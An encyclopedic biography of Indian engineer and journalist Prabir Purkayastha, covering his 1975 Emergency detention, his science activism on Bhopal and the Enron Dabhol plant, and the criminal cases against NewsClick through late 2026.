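# Prabir Purkayastha: engineer, science activist and founder-editor of NewsClick

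## Who is Prabir Purkayastha, and why was he jailed during the Emergency?

Prabir Purkayastha is an Indian engineer, science activist and journalist. He made his career in power plant control systems and helped found the Delhi Science Forum, a voluntary group that analyses science and technology policy for the public. In 2009 he set up NewsClick, a news site that covers farmers', workers' and students' movements. Indira Gandhi's government jailed him without trial for a year from September 1975, when he was a student. He was jailed again under Narendra Modi, from October 2023 until May 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled his arrest illegal.

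The main source for Purkayastha's early life is his memoir, *Keeping Up the Good Fight*, published in October 2023, days after his second arrest. According to the Supreme Court advocate Sanjay Hegde in The Wire's *Purkayastha Autobiography*, he wrote it between the opening of a criminal case against NewsClick and that arrest. Dayal (2024), in *Political Autobiography of a Midnight's Child*, adds that Purkayastha knew the arrest would come sooner or later. He was therefore recalling 1975 nearly five decades later, during a new conflict with the state, and most of the memoir's reviewers admire him. There is a good deal of other evidence about the 1975 arrest, but much less about his politics and his life in jail.

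### Education and early politics

His year of birth is uncertain. He calls himself "as old as the Indian republic", which dates from January 1950. But the same passage, as Hegde quotes it, mentions a life "of more than 75 years", which would put his birth in 1948 or earlier.

He studied first at Bengal Engineering College, near Calcutta. After some months in Kanpur, he went to an engineering college in Allahabad for a master's degree. His thesis work took him to Delhi, where he ran computer calculations at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT). Harsh Mander, reviewing the memoir for The Wire, describes him spending all his free time at nearby Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU), in the canteens and on the lawns where factions of the left argued. He did not enroll there until August 1975, according to a Scroll excerpt from the historian Gyan Prakash's book *Emergency Chronicles* (2018). Nivedita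 Menon, who teaches at JNU, writes in CounterPunch's *Keeping Up the Good Fight in India* that he was a doctoral student at its School of Computer and System Sciences. He had not yet taken the oral examination for his master's. Dayal mentions that he was trying to write a doctoral thesis, but neither Dayal nor Menon reports that he finished it.

His politics date from the late 1960s in Bengal. Mander names as influences the war in Vietnam, the Paris students who occupied their campuses in 1968, and the food movement in Bengal, a wave of protest over scarce and costly grain. Purkayastha recalls a "gooseflesh moment" on first reading *The Communist Manifesto*, and says that Marx's way of framing problems drew him more than liberal romanticism did. He decided to support a party when he heard a speech by Hare Krishna Konar of the Kisan Sabha, a peasant organisation that was then leading landless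 people to occupy the surplus land of big owners, by force if need be.

Purkayastha chose the Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), and has stayed with it. The party split from the older Communist Party of India (CPI) in 1964, contests elections, and has governed the states of West Bengal, Kerala and Tripura. To its left were the Naxalites, Maoists who took up armed revolution after a peasant uprising at Naxalbari in 1967. In a passage that Dayal quotes, Purkayastha explains why he joined neither the Naxalites nor the CPI. The Naxalites held that India had never become truly independent and was still half feudal, with a capitalist class that merely served foreign interests. The CPI believed that the ruling Congress party was breaking up feudalism and might lead the country past capitalism altogether. Purkayastha thought that "one grossly overestimated feudalism and the other underestimated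 capitalist forces in India". He also turned down the Trotskyists.

The quarrel mattered in practice because a communist who thought that Congress was moving towards socialism had a reason to stand by it in a crisis, and in 1975 the CPI did support the Emergency. Purkayastha's position on violence is harder to work out. Dayal calls him a pacifist, which fits poorly with his admiration for the Vietnamese resistance and for forcible land occupations. Mander describes his position more exactly, saying that he takes Marx's remarks on the role of force in history to mean the coercive power of oppressed classes, which need not involve killing.

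### The Emergency and MISA

In June 1975 the Allahabad High Court annulled Indira Gandhi's election to parliament because she had used unfair means in the campaign. Just before midnight on 25 June the president, on her recommendation, declared a state of Emergency, citing a threat to internal security. It lasted 21 months. According to Penguin India, the Indian publisher of *Emergency Chronicles*, people lost their constitutional rights to speak and assemble freely, newspapers were censored, judges had less power to review government actions, and opposition leaders faced arrest. Princeton University Press, in its summary of the book, adds that the government arrested and tortured people by the tens of thousands, razed slums and forcibly sterilised the poor.

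Many of those jailed were held under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA), which let officials detain people without trial. Parliament had passed it in 1971, at the time of the war over Bangladesh. Prakash told Suchitra Vijayan in an interview that Gandhi had then assured members she would use it only against external threats. He sees this as part of a pattern older than Gandhi, in which Indian governments took special powers for places they considered exceptional, such as Kashmir and the north-east, and those powers gradually became normal.

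Early in the Emergency, on 8 July 1975, the police surrounded the hostels at JNU and raided the campus. In ThePrint's *Cook, not conspirator*, the historian Sohail Hashmi, who was among those detained, recalls that they had a list of names written in Urdu. They also took away a professor's cook, whom they mistook for a conspirator. According to Prakash, the police arrested roughly 30 students that night.

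### The arrest of 25 September 1975

In September the university expelled Ashoklata Jain, an elected councillor of the students' union, whom Purkayastha later married. The Students' Federation of India (SFI), a student organisation close to the CPI(M), called a strike. Shortly before nine on the second morning, Maneka Gandhi, a student at the School of Languages and the wife of the prime minister's younger son, Sanjay, arrived there for a class. The union's president, Devi Prasad Tripathi, who was with Purkayastha and others, asked her to respect the boycott. According to Prakash, she shouted that their heads would roll, and left. Sanjay Gandhi then telephoned the police to complain that JNU was full of subversives. Prakash told Vijayan that Sanjay had no authority to give the police orders and that they could have ignored him.

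At about ten a black Ambassador, the car Indian officials usually used, stopped near the students who were picketing the school. Tripathi had just walked off to the library. P.S. Bhinder, a deputy inspector general of the Delhi police, got out in plain clothes and asked Purkayastha whether he was Tripathi. Purkayastha said no. Bhinder's men, also in plain clothes, pushed him towards the car. His friends pulled him free for a moment, but the officers beat them back and lifted him onto the rear seat. When one student reached for the ignition key, Bhinder dragged her away by the hair and threw her to the ground. The car reversed at speed and headed for the gate with Purkayastha's legs sticking out of the open door.

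The police left behind T.R. Anand, a deputy superintendent. The crowd caught him as he tried to slip out of the gate and beat him until calmer people stepped in. Nobody on campus yet knew that the kidnappers were policemen, and a student went to report a kidnapping at the local station. Bhinder meanwhile drove to another station, told the duty officer to hold Purkayastha for arrest under MISA, and left. He still believed that he had Tripathi. Prakash writes that both men were thin and wore glasses but did not otherwise look alike.

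There was no warrant until late that night, when the additional district magistrate, P. Ghosh, signed one on the direction of his superiors. Prakash told Seema Chishti in an October 2023 interview for The Wire that the police had intimidated Ghosh into signing. The police did not supply the grounds until 30 September, in a report that described Purkayastha as a "staunch SFI worker" who had tried to keep students out of class. They also wrote that his political image had cast a spell over Jain within weeks of his arrival. The officer assigned to report on student politics at JNU had never mentioned Purkayastha.

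When his supporters went to court, the police denied any mistake. They said an inspector and two sub-inspectors had driven in at 9.30 and calmly executed a pending warrant. Maneka Gandhi backed them, claiming that she had seen the arrest while sitting on the lawns and that none of the officers was a Sikh. Bhinder was a Sikh, and the car's logbook contradicted her account. The Home Ministry consulted the Intelligence Bureau after four members of parliament complained, and the Bureau had no information that Purkayastha had actively helped organise the boycott.

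Part of the police case was still close to the truth. By Prakash's account, Purkayastha was standing on that road to talk students out of going to class, and he had been in the group that stopped Maneka Gandhi. He was taking part in the strike, though he was not the man Bhinder wanted. The police seized him in particular because they mistook him for Tripathi, but that does not explain why they kept him after catching the real Tripathi, about a month later according to Murthy (2024), in *Prabir Purkayastha's fight against two Emergencies in India*. Prakash says that releasing Purkayastha would have exposed Bhinder, and that officials lied to protect Bhinder.

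Prakash's reconstruction relies mainly on documents. He was at JNU in 1975 and knew of Purkayastha, but he was not at the scene and heard the news that evening. Bhagavan (2019), in a review that disputes parts of its constitutional argument, credits the book with drawing on police reports and oral accounts while key records, including Indira Gandhi's own papers, remained closed.

Much of the documentation comes from the Shah Commission, which the next government set up in May 1977 to inquire into the abuses of the Emergency. It was led by a retired chief justice, J.C. Shah, and delivered its last report in August 1978, according to Ashoka University's *Shah Commission Papers*. Its file on the detention of "Pravir Purkayastha" runs to 138 pages. Ashoka University's *Catalogue of the Papers of Shah Commission* lists the contents: statements by Purkayastha, three other people and Anand, the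 officer left behind at the gate; extracts from the statements of Ghosh, Ghosh's superior and the local police superintendent; and a police note on Purkayastha's activities. The catalogue refers readers to the commission's second interim report for more on the case. Prakash told Chishti that the report gives it "quite a few pages", and that he found a lot more in the depositions.

The inquiry had little effect on the officials. According to a description posted with an online copy of the Shah Commission report, parliament created special courts for Emergency cases in 1979, but the Supreme Court later found them improperly constituted, and no trials took place. Bhinder rose to become commissioner of the Delhi police.

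### A year in jail

In November 1975 Purkayastha's mother applied for parole, and a lawyer, N.M. Ghatate, filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to decide whether a detention is lawful. Ghatate also requested parole so that Purkayastha could sit his master's examination in Allahabad. In December three senior JNU faculty members petitioned for his release, with affidavits from students who had seen the abduction. The Delhi High Court granted parole. The Delhi administration wanted to appeal, but the Supreme Court was closed for the winter vacation, and the administration did not release him. On 1 January 1976 it moved him in handcuffs to Naini jail, near Allahabad, where he took the oral examination. Three days later he was back in Tihar, Delhi's main jail.

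The memoir is nearly the only source for the rest of the year, which Purkayastha spent in jail, first in Tihar and later in Agra. He recounts a spell in solitary confinement and a hunger strike, which Mander says he does without self-pity or bravado. Mostly he describes a crowded barracks where the government held its opponents together: socialists, dissident Congress politicians, the CPI(M), and the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist volunteer body from whose political wing today's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) descends. The prisoners debated, read, pieced together news from family visits, and took turns in the kitchen, where Purkayastha says he was no use. After his own arrest, Tripathi joined him in speaking for the CPI(M) in the jail. The CPI(M) and the RSS both hated Congress, and Prakash remembers Purkayastha saying later that he had been on friendly terms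 with the RSS men.

The prisoners had some protection because of their numbers and because some of them might one day rule the country. Purkayastha writes that the jailers knew of this possibility and treated them accordingly.

### Silence and assent

Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost it heavily. Purkayastha drew the main lesson of the period from that result: "Don't take people's silence for assent." Dayal, then a reporter in Delhi, agrees that people at first seemed to approve of the Emergency and then rejected it as soon as they had a vote. In his memoir, Purkayastha applies the lesson to the present and predicts that control of the media and a show of freedom can work only for a short time. That prediction has not yet come true, since Modi won a third term in 2024.

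The book calls the Modi years an "Emergency without a name", but much of its argument is about how they differ from Indira Gandhi's Emergency. Purkayastha considers ideology the deepest difference. He argues that Congress under Gandhi oppressed people without treating any community as outsiders, while the RSS and the BJP want a Hindu nation in which minorities are second-class citizens. He acknowledges the attack on the largely Muslim residents of Turkman Gate in Delhi during a slum clearance, but attributes it to the demolition and sterilisation drives rather than to a policy of exclusion. The historian Ramachandra Guha, who faults Gandhi for turning her party into a family firm, draws the same contrast between her and Modi on religion.

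A second difference is that the present government can count on an organised movement to intimidate its critics on the streets, whereas Sanjay Gandhi had toughs but no such movement behind them. The methods have changed too. In 1975 newspapers had to submit their copy to censors, and the authorities could stop the presses by cutting off the electricity. Nobody can censor millions of social media users that way, so Purkayastha argues in *Does Every Generation Have to Face an Emergency?* that the government makes an example of a few, with police cases filed all over the country, and others stay silent out of fear.

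Others reject the comparison, for opposite reasons. A Firstpost columnist argues that it trivialises what people suffered in the 1970s. The columnist recalls that by May 1976 the government admitted to holding 7,000 people merely for circulating underground literature, and that the press could not report the killings at Turkman Gate. Today's media, the columnist argues, would make such concealment impossible. Prakash avoids the phrase "undeclared Emergency" because he finds it too mild. He told Chishti that Indira Gandhi censored the press out of weakness, because she did not control it, and that she never had the popular following or the ground troops of the present rulers.

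The Firstpost column has the better case on formal measures, because no government since 2014 has suspended fundamental rights across the country or put censors over every newspaper. But Purkayastha concedes that the media are harder to muzzle now. He claims that a government can frighten critics through the ordinary courts and police while elections continue and the constitution remains in force, and that claim could be true even though the Emergency put more people in prison.

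## What did he do as a power engineer and science activist?

Purkayastha worked as an engineer for much of the time between his two arrests, but the public record contains few details of his jobs. Monthly Review's short biography, *Prabir Purkayastha*, lists the power, telecom and software sectors but gives no employers or dates. Dayal counts him among India's most experienced engineers in control systems for nuclear and other power plants, the equipment that keeps temperatures, pressures and flows within set limits.

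In a passage from his memoir that Hegde quotes in The Wire, Purkayastha recalls that he was a consultant with Steag, a German power company, when he set up NewsClick in 2009. He commuted from Gurgaon to an office in Noida, went on to NewsClick in Delhi in the evening and got home late. From 2013 to 2017 he was a consultant at the software company Thoughtworks. Neither the biography nor the memoir's reviewers name his employers in the 1980s and 1990s or say what year he started at Steag, but there is far more evidence about his activism.

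### The Delhi Science Forum

In 1978, the year after the Emergency ended, Purkayastha and other scientists and engineers founded the Delhi Science Forum (DSF). They believed that officials kept the public out of decisions about trade, patents, electricity and telecoms by presenting them as matters for experts, even though they had social and political consequences. AIPSN, the national network to which the Forum belongs, says in its profile *Delhi Science Forum (DSF), Delhi* that the Forum runs campaigns and seminars, publishes, and goes to court. It also takes science to people without formal schooling through street plays and slide shows. By 2003 Purkayastha was the Forum's secretary.

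The Forum was one of many voluntary groups in the people's science movement, which popularises science and wants it to be accountable to ordinary people. Some of these groups, such as the influential Kerala Shastra Sahithya Parishat, were older than the Forum. In 1987 the groups sent four travelling troupes through some 500 villages and towns, and the Forum ran the secretariat. The government helped pay for the tour but soon fell out with the organisers over their criticism of its policies. In 1989 the groups formally united as the All India People's Science Network (AIPSN).

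Purkayastha gave this work four aims, according to Mander's review for The Wire. Scientists and technologists should be accountable to ordinary people, who therefore need to understand what the experts are doing and whom it affects. The movement should spread "scientific temper", an Indian phrase for the habit of judging claims by reason and evidence. It should also oppose tying research to private profit. Finally, India should become self-reliant in science and technology instead of depending on the rich industrialised countries.

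Purkayastha's activism does not make him an opponent of modern technology, because the Forum's quarrel was with the companies and governments that controlled it. *Bhopal gas disaster*, an article by members of the movement, distinguishes the Forum from activists who regard science itself as a Western imposition on Indian culture. The Forum's members also thought that a popular movement could learn enough to argue with official experts as equals, and they had a chance to show this after the Bhopal disaster in December 1984.

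### The Bhopal investigation

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Early official estimates put the dead at 1,700. The courts that later handled compensation counted more than 5,000, and *Bhopal gas disaster* puts the toll over the years at more than 20,000.

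Purkayastha and Dinesh Abrol, a fellow engineer and co-founder of the Forum, were in Bhopal from 9 to 11 December. They visited the worst-hit areas around the plant and interviewed its workers, engineers and managers, as well as local doctors, scientists, politicians and journalists. Colleagues who stayed behind gathered other material and consulted experts. The Forum released its report on 18 December and reprinted it the following April as *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (1985). In its own history of the disaster, the CPI(M) (2010) credits the Forum with the first report by any organisation.

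The plant used methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very toxic liquid, to make an insecticide. Water and other contaminants got into a large storage tank and set off a runaway reaction, which heated the MIC until it escaped as gas. Three systems should have limited the damage: refrigeration to keep the tank below 0°C and slow any reaction, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, and a flare tower to burn it.

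The Forum's report concluded that all three were too small for a release on this scale. Managers had also switched off the refrigeration about six months earlier to save money, so the tank's temperature was between 11 and 26°C. The tank's alarm was faulty. There were no gas detectors, and workers relied on their eyes, which begin to sting only at about 100 times the permissible concentration.

Much of the report compared Bhopal with Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia, where the technology came from. The American plant had an extra emergency scrubber and computerised controls, while Bhopal ran its safety systems by hand. The American plant also used MIC almost as fast as it produced it, so it stored little, while Bhopal kept a large tank of it. The company had withheld details of the process and its hazards from the Indian authorities. Hospitals did not know what they were treating, and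 nobody had told residents to shut their windows or hold a wet cloth over their faces. The Forum also blamed the government for licensing an imported design without examining it properly.

Union Carbide at first denied much of this, but its officials soon confirmed many of the facts at US press conferences held to reassure Americans that nothing similar could happen in their country. The company's own investigators, whom CPI(M) quotes, found that the refrigeration had been off since June 1984, the flare tower was out of service and the scrubber was on standby. The company later argued that a disgruntled worker had deliberately put water into the tank.

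The Indian government's scientists reached conclusions close to the Forum's. In their *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas Leakage*, Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues (1985) blamed faulty design and inadequate precautions. They dismissed sabotage as "obviously an afterthought", according to a news report that Sikh Heritage Education reposted. Sriramachari (2004), a pathologist who studied the victims, says their explanations included the long storage of 42 tons of MIC, the idle refrigeration system and the failure of the gas-neutralising equipment.

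How the water got in is still in dispute, but the Forum's main finding does not depend on the answer. Even if someone sabotaged the tank, working safety systems of the right size should have reduced the harm. The company agreed that the systems were not working, which is very strong evidence.

The criticism of the design is more debatable. It also mattered more for the American parent company, which could more easily blame its subsidiary for bad maintenance than for bad design. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*, a later engineering analysis, describes the process as efficient and reliable on paper but focuses more on how plants behave in practice. It also cites a September 1984 survey of the West Virginia plant that warned Union Carbide of a possible runaway reaction in an MIC tank there. On 14 February 1989, India's Central Bureau of Investigation won American permission to inspect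 that plant and compare its safety systems with Bhopal's. The same day, India's Supreme Court began to settle the whole case for $470 million, and the settlement stopped the inspection.

The report gave Purkayastha some official standing. On 4 December 1985 oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, leaked from the Shriram fertiliser factory in Delhi and, according to Peoples Dispatch, put more than 700 people in hospital. The Supreme Court appointed him to a three-member committee to examine the plant's safety and advise whether it could reopen. The Court's judgment made companies liable for such accidents even without proof of negligence. The case also led to the removal of industries from Delhi, whether or not they were dangerous, which the Forum came to regret. Workers lost their jobs or faced long, expensive journeys.

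The Shriram leak also complicates the argument for self-reliance, because Shriram was an Indian company. Bhopal is good evidence that a country needs its own engineers who can judge what it imports, but not that home-grown industry is safer.

### Enron's power plant at Dabhol

The dispute over the Dabhol power plant was closer to Purkayastha's work as an engineer. After a financial crisis in 1991, India opened electricity generation to private and foreign investors. The state electricity boards could not afford to build new plants, and supporters of the policy expected private companies to build them instead. In June 1992 the American energy company Enron signed a memorandum, without competitive bidding, with the board in Maharashtra, the state that includes Bombay. It was for a plant of about 2,000 megawatts on the coast at Dabhol, equal to a fifth of the state's existing capacity.

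Enron's supporters had a serious case. Prayas's *Power Purchase Agreement* (1995), a critical review of the contract, acknowledges that the company offered to pay penalties if it finished late, fell short on capacity or used more fuel than promised. Gas also burns more cleanly than coal, and the promised price looked reasonable, at Rs 2.40 per unit (one kilowatt-hour) in the original deal and Rs 1.89 after a renegotiation in 1995.

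The contract, known as a power purchase agreement, ran for 20 years and split the price into two charges. Wagle (1997) explains in *The Enron Story* that the board paid an energy charge, mostly for fuel, on the electricity it took. It also paid a capacity charge to cover the cost of building, maintaining and insuring the plant. The board owed the capacity charge whenever the plant was available, even if it took no electricity. Such charges are common because lenders will rarely finance a power station whose only customer is free to stop paying, but they leave the customer with the risk that demand will be lower than expected.

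Purkayastha (2001), in *Hard Decisions Needed on Enron*, gave figures for the first phase, which opened in 1999 and burned naphtha, an oil product, until the gas facilities were ready. It had a capacity of 748 megawatts. The capacity charge was Rs 95 crore a month (a crore is ten million) and fuel cost about Rs 3 per unit. Running without a break for a 30-day month, the plant could produce about 54 crore units. The bill then depended on how much the board bought:

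| Share of output bought | Units bought (crore) | Average price per unit (Rs) | Monthly bill (Rs crore) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | – | 95 |
| 40% | 21.5 | 7.41 | 160 |
| 82% | 44.2 | 5.15 | 227 |

The board was actually taking about 40 per cent. Enron's defenders argued that the board had only itself to blame for the high price, since buying more would spread the capacity charge over more units. Purkayastha replied that this confused the average price with the total bill. Each extra unit still cost Rs 3 in fuel, and the board could get power elsewhere for less. The state regulator had also ordered the board to use the plants with the lowest running costs first. Purkayastha estimated that taking 82 per cent would have added more than Rs 300 crore to the board's losses. On these figures, he was right that the board did better to leave much of the plant idle, even though it still had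 to pay the capacity charge.

The second phase, of 1,444 megawatts, looked likely to be far worse. It would run on imported liquefied gas, and the board would have to pay for enough fuel to run the plant at 82 per cent of capacity, whether or not it took the electricity. Prayas Energy Group's *Summary and Comments on Important Observations and Findings in Part I* (2001) puts the expected bill for both phases at about Rs 6,000 crore a year, more than the state's development budget of Rs 5,818 crore.

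These figures come from a review that the Maharashtra government ordered under Madhav Godbole, a former head of India's Home Ministry. His committee included the chairman of an infrastructure finance company, so it was not made up of opponents of private enterprise. It found about Rs 930 crore a year in excess charges. As Prayas Energy Group's *Godbole Committee on Enron Project* (2001) explains, the board was paying for a terminal that could process 5 million tonnes of gas a year when the plant needed 2.1 million, and Enron planned to sell the spare capacity cheaply to its own subsidiary. The World Bank had warned in 1993 that the plant was too big for the expected demand and that Indian coal and gas would be cheaper.

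Purkayastha went further than the committee on the cost of construction. He put it at Rs 5.02 crore per megawatt for the first phase, compared with Rs 3.18 crore at a plant in Kerala that state-owned NTPC built in the same period.

Enron's defenders pointed to the board's failings. It lost over 30 per cent of its electricity to theft and poor transmission, and a recession had cut demand. The committee tested this argument by assuming that the board recovered most of its losses, doubled what it charged farmers and sold 36 per cent more electricity to everyone else. Even then, households could avoid a price rise only if Dabhol's price stayed near Rs 4.10 per unit. At Rs 4.50, their rates would have to rise by 26 per cent.

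Prashad and Purkayastha (2002), *Enron Blowout*, a short book he wrote with the historian Vijay Prashad, makes the wider argument that privatisation is global corporations' theft of the commons, meaning resources that belong to everyone. *New from LeftWord* (2003), a notice in the CPI(M)'s weekly People's Democracy, highlights the gap between the promised Rs 2.40 and the Rs 7.20 that the board eventually paid. Dabhol is strong evidence against secret contracts without competing bids, but much weaker evidence against private power in general. The committee wanted to restructure the project and, according to The Hindu's *Godbole Committee against scrapping Enron* (2001), did not recommend cancelling either phase.

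Purkayastha also suspected corruption, and asked how else the board could have agreed to such overpayments. Human Rights Watch quotes a state cabinet committee as writing in 1995 that "several unseen factors and forces" seemed to have helped Enron. The Godbole Committee concluded that officials had deliberately chosen assumptions that made the price look low, which is evidence of deception but does not prove bribery. Godbole and one colleague wanted a judicial inquiry, but the other three members considered this outside the committee's remit.

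Dabhol fits his case for self-reliance better than Shriram does. Its fuel was imported and much of the price was in dollars, while the rupee had been losing about 8 per cent of its value a year. According to Wagle, critics also complained that the American turbines had not been tested enough in use and that a competitive Indian alternative existed.

In April 2001 Purkayastha proposed three ways to deal with the Dabhol contract. An inquiry could establish corruption, which would void the contract, the state regulator could set a fair price, or the government could take over the plant and pay compensation based on a reasonable return. By then Maharashtra had stopped paying. *Background on Enron's Dabhol Power Project* (2002), by U.S. House of Representatives staff, records that Enron began arbitration that month and shut the first phase in May. In June it stopped work on the second phase, which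 was 90 per cent complete.

Enron went bankrupt at the end of the year. Dalal (2002), in *Buying DPC power*, noted that even if the plant restarted, the regulator's rule would make the board buy from it last. In 2005 a company led by NTPC and the state-owned gas supplier GAIL took over the plant. This was close to the takeover Purkayastha had suggested, although it came about by negotiation.

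## What is NewsClick, why was he arrested in 2023, and what have the courts decided?

Purkayastha remains editor-in-chief of NewsClick, the news site he founded in 2009, and is a director of PPK NewsClick Studio, the company that runs it. The criminal cases against him mostly concern the site's foreign funding.

Neville Roy Singham, a businessman of Indian origin, owned Thoughtworks while Purkayastha worked there. In April 2018 an American company, Worldwide Media Holdings, bought shares in NewsClick for $1.5 million, or Rs 9.59 crore. Alt News (2026) reports that Indian investigators trace Worldwide Media to Jason Pfetcher, an associate of Singham's. They also object to a further Rs 28 crore that NewsClick received from abroad for services between 2018 and 2022, because they doubt that it delivered services worth that much.

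NewsClick agrees that it took the investment and maintains that it did so legally, through ordinary banking channels. Five separate proceedings have followed:

| Subject | Agency | Started | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating and breach of trust over the 2018 investment | Delhi Police, Economic Offences Wing | August 2020 | High Court cancelled the case in May 2026; police preparing to appeal |
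| Money laundering | Enforcement Directorate | September 2020 | High Court cancelled the case in May 2026; appeal before the Supreme Court |
| Terrorism and conspiracy | Delhi Police, Special Cell | August 2023 | Pending |
| Foreign contributions | Central Bureau of Investigation | October 2023 | Under investigation; Purkayastha has protection from arrest |
| Foreign-exchange rules | Enforcement Directorate | Not reported | Penalty of Rs 184 crore in February 2026 |

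### The foreign-investment case

The Delhi Police opened the first case on 26 August 2020 by registering a First Information Report (FIR), the police record that starts a criminal investigation. The New York Times wrote about Singham three years later, so its article cannot have prompted the case.

According to *ED moves SC against Delhi HC order quashing PMLA case against NewsClick* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the police alleged that the company had greatly overvalued its shares to get round a 26 per cent limit on foreign ownership of digital news sites. A higher share price gives a foreign investor a smaller stake for the same money. The police also alleged that the company had siphoned off more than 45 per cent of the investment as salaries, consultancy fees and rent.

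The overvaluation theory is weak even if the shares were overpriced. Worldwide Media paid Rs 11,510 per share, against a valuation of Rs 9,188, and got 7.69 per cent of the company. At the lower price, the same money would have bought about 9.5 per cent, still far below the 26 per cent limit. The investor would have crossed that limit only if the shares were worth less than a quarter of what it paid.

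On 2 September 2020 the Enforcement Directorate (ED), the central agency that investigates money laundering and foreign-exchange violations, opened its own case. It recorded the case in an Enforcement Case Information Report (ECIR), an internal document that serves much the same purpose as an FIR. Under the Prevention of Money Laundering Act (PMLA), money counts as laundered only if it came from another crime listed in the Act, known as the predicate offence. The ED relied on the police FIR for the predicate offence.

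In February 2021 the ED raided NewsClick's office and the homes of Purkayastha and several employees. The search of his home lasted 113 hours. According to Roy's *Supreme Court seeks response from NewsClick, Prabir Purkayastha on ED plea*, the agency detained him there throughout. That summer the Delhi High Court ordered the agencies not to arrest him or take other coercive steps while it considered his challenge.

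The court did not decide until 29 May 2026, when Justice Neena Bansal Krishna quashed both the FIR and the ECIR, cancelling the proceedings without a trial. She concluded that even if everything the police alleged were true, it would not amount to a crime.

Much of her reasoning relied on the government's own replies. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had told the police that the investment came in under the "automatic route", which needs no prior government approval, and that NewsClick had issued and reported the shares on time. The police had copied this into a status report for the court, though Purkayastha complained that they left it out of a later one. NewsClick had also asked the information ministry in December 2017, before it took the money, whether the ownership limits on print media applied to it. The ministry answered in January 2018 that online publications were not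 print media. The 26 per cent limit did not exist at the time.

Krishna reasoned that cheating requires a victim, and that the only possible one, Worldwide Media, had never complained. Criminal breach of trust requires someone to misuse property entrusted to them, but Worldwide Media had simply bought shares. She treated the share price as an economic decision, and salaries and rent as normal costs for a news company, even if NewsClick overpaid.

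The money-laundering case ended with the FIR because it no longer had a predicate offence. A breach of the Foreign Exchange Management Act could not serve as one because the PMLA does not list it. The ED argued there was a criminal conspiracy, but Krishna found that it had not identified any illegal aim or method. After about a year and a half of investigation, she wrote, there was "not a whisper of any incriminating allegation".

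She also called the proceedings malicious and an "arbitrary attack" on free journalism. This finding has less support than her finding that there was no crime. She inferred bad faith from how the agencies behaved, and Newslaundry's *‘Attack on free press, fishing exercise’* (2026) quotes her describing a "fishing and roving exercise" in the company's finances. Investigators can be stubborn without being malicious, but neither agency dropped its case after the central bank's reply had removed the main basis of the FIR.

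The ED appealed to the Supreme Court in October 2026. It objects that Krishna quashed the ECIR without examining the merits of the laundering case, and that she took five months to deliver her judgment. But if a laundering case cannot survive without a predicate offence, its other merits do not matter unless someone revives the police FIR. The police had not appealed when the Supreme Court took up the matter on 6 November, although the ED's lawyer told the judges that the police were preparing to.

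The court issued notice, asking NewsClick and Purkayastha to respond before it rules. According to The New Indian Express' *SC seeks NewsClick, Purkayastha reply on ED's plea against quashing PMLA case* (2026), the ED's lawyer asked for four more weeks because a senior colleague was unavailable, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi replied that the appeal did not inspire confidence. IANS's *SC issues notice to NewsClick, Prabir Purkayastha on ED plea against quashing* (2026) gives the next hearing date as 14 December.

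### The penalty and the foreign-contribution case

Krishna's ruling did not cover the Rs 184 crore penalty that the ED had imposed three months earlier for breaches of foreign-exchange law. That law is mainly civil, so the ED can impose a penalty without proving a crime. The penalty is nearly five times the roughly Rs 38 crore that the agency says NewsClick received from abroad. The central bank's reply could help NewsClick contest the part of the penalty that relates to the 2018 investment, but it does not deal with the later payments for services.

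The Central Bureau of Investigation, the national police agency, opened its case in October 2023, days after Purkayastha's arrest. It alleges violations of the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, which controls donations from abroad and bars news companies from taking them. PEN International, the writers' organisation, says that in July 2025 the Delhi High Court granted him anticipatory bail, which protects him from arrest while the investigation continues. The judge was Krishna, who also granted him anticipatory bail in the laundering case.

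### The UAPA case

In August 2023 The New York Times reported that organisations linked to Singham had financed a worldwide network that critics accused of promoting the Chinese government's views. On 17 August the Delhi Police's Special Cell, which handles terrorism, registered a new FIR under the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act (UAPA), India's main anti-terrorism law. Under the Act's terrorism provisions, a judge must refuse bail if the accusations appear true from the police's own papers, so the accused can spend years in jail before trial.

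The FIR lists unlawful activity, terrorist acts, raising money for terrorism, conspiracy and promoting enmity between groups. The police allege that Purkayastha and Singham discussed how to produce a map of India that left out Kashmir and showed Arunachal Pradesh, a north-eastern state that China claims, as disputed territory. They also mention the farmers' protests. At a hearing in October 2023, the government's lawyer spoke of a conspiracy involving Rs 75 crore, about twice the ED's figure, according to Newslaundry's *Delhi HC reserves order as NewsClick founder insists ‘not a penny’* (2023).

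On 30 March 2024, the police filed their charge sheet, which sets out the evidence and asks for a trial. According to ThePrint's *Delhi police submits sanctions before court to prosecute NewsClick founder Purkayastha*, the accusations include taking money to spread pro-China propaganda and conspiring with the People's Alliance for Democracy and Secularism to sabotage the 2019 general election.

NewsClick denies receiving any "funding or instructions from China or Chinese entities", according to Newslaundry's *Delhi cops file chargesheet against NewsClick in UAPA case* (2024). Purkayastha's lawyer, Kapil Sibal, argued that nobody had published the alleged map or found it on his client's devices, and that the police had not connected Purkayastha to any incident at the farmers' protests.

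The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Nobody disputes that NewsClick took the American investment, but it could have taken money from Singham's circle without taking any from China. To prove their case, the police would need to show that the money served a plan to commit acts that the UAPA prohibits. Sympathy for a foreign government is not terrorism, so publishing articles favourable to China would not be enough.

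Testimony from Amit Chakravarty, NewsClick's head of human resources, might help the prosecution. The police arrested him too, and he later became an approver, an accused person who testifies for the prosecution in return for a pardon. He would know about the company's payments, but an approver has a strong reason to say what the prosecution wants to hear.

Purkayastha says that the second FIR merely repeats the first. He says the authorities invented it to jail him because the High Court had protected him from arrest in the investment case. The order of events is consistent with this, but the Times report also appeared between the two cases, and the allegations about the map and the election go well beyond share prices. He asked the Delhi High Court to quash this FIR as well, and in February 2024 the court asked the police to respond.

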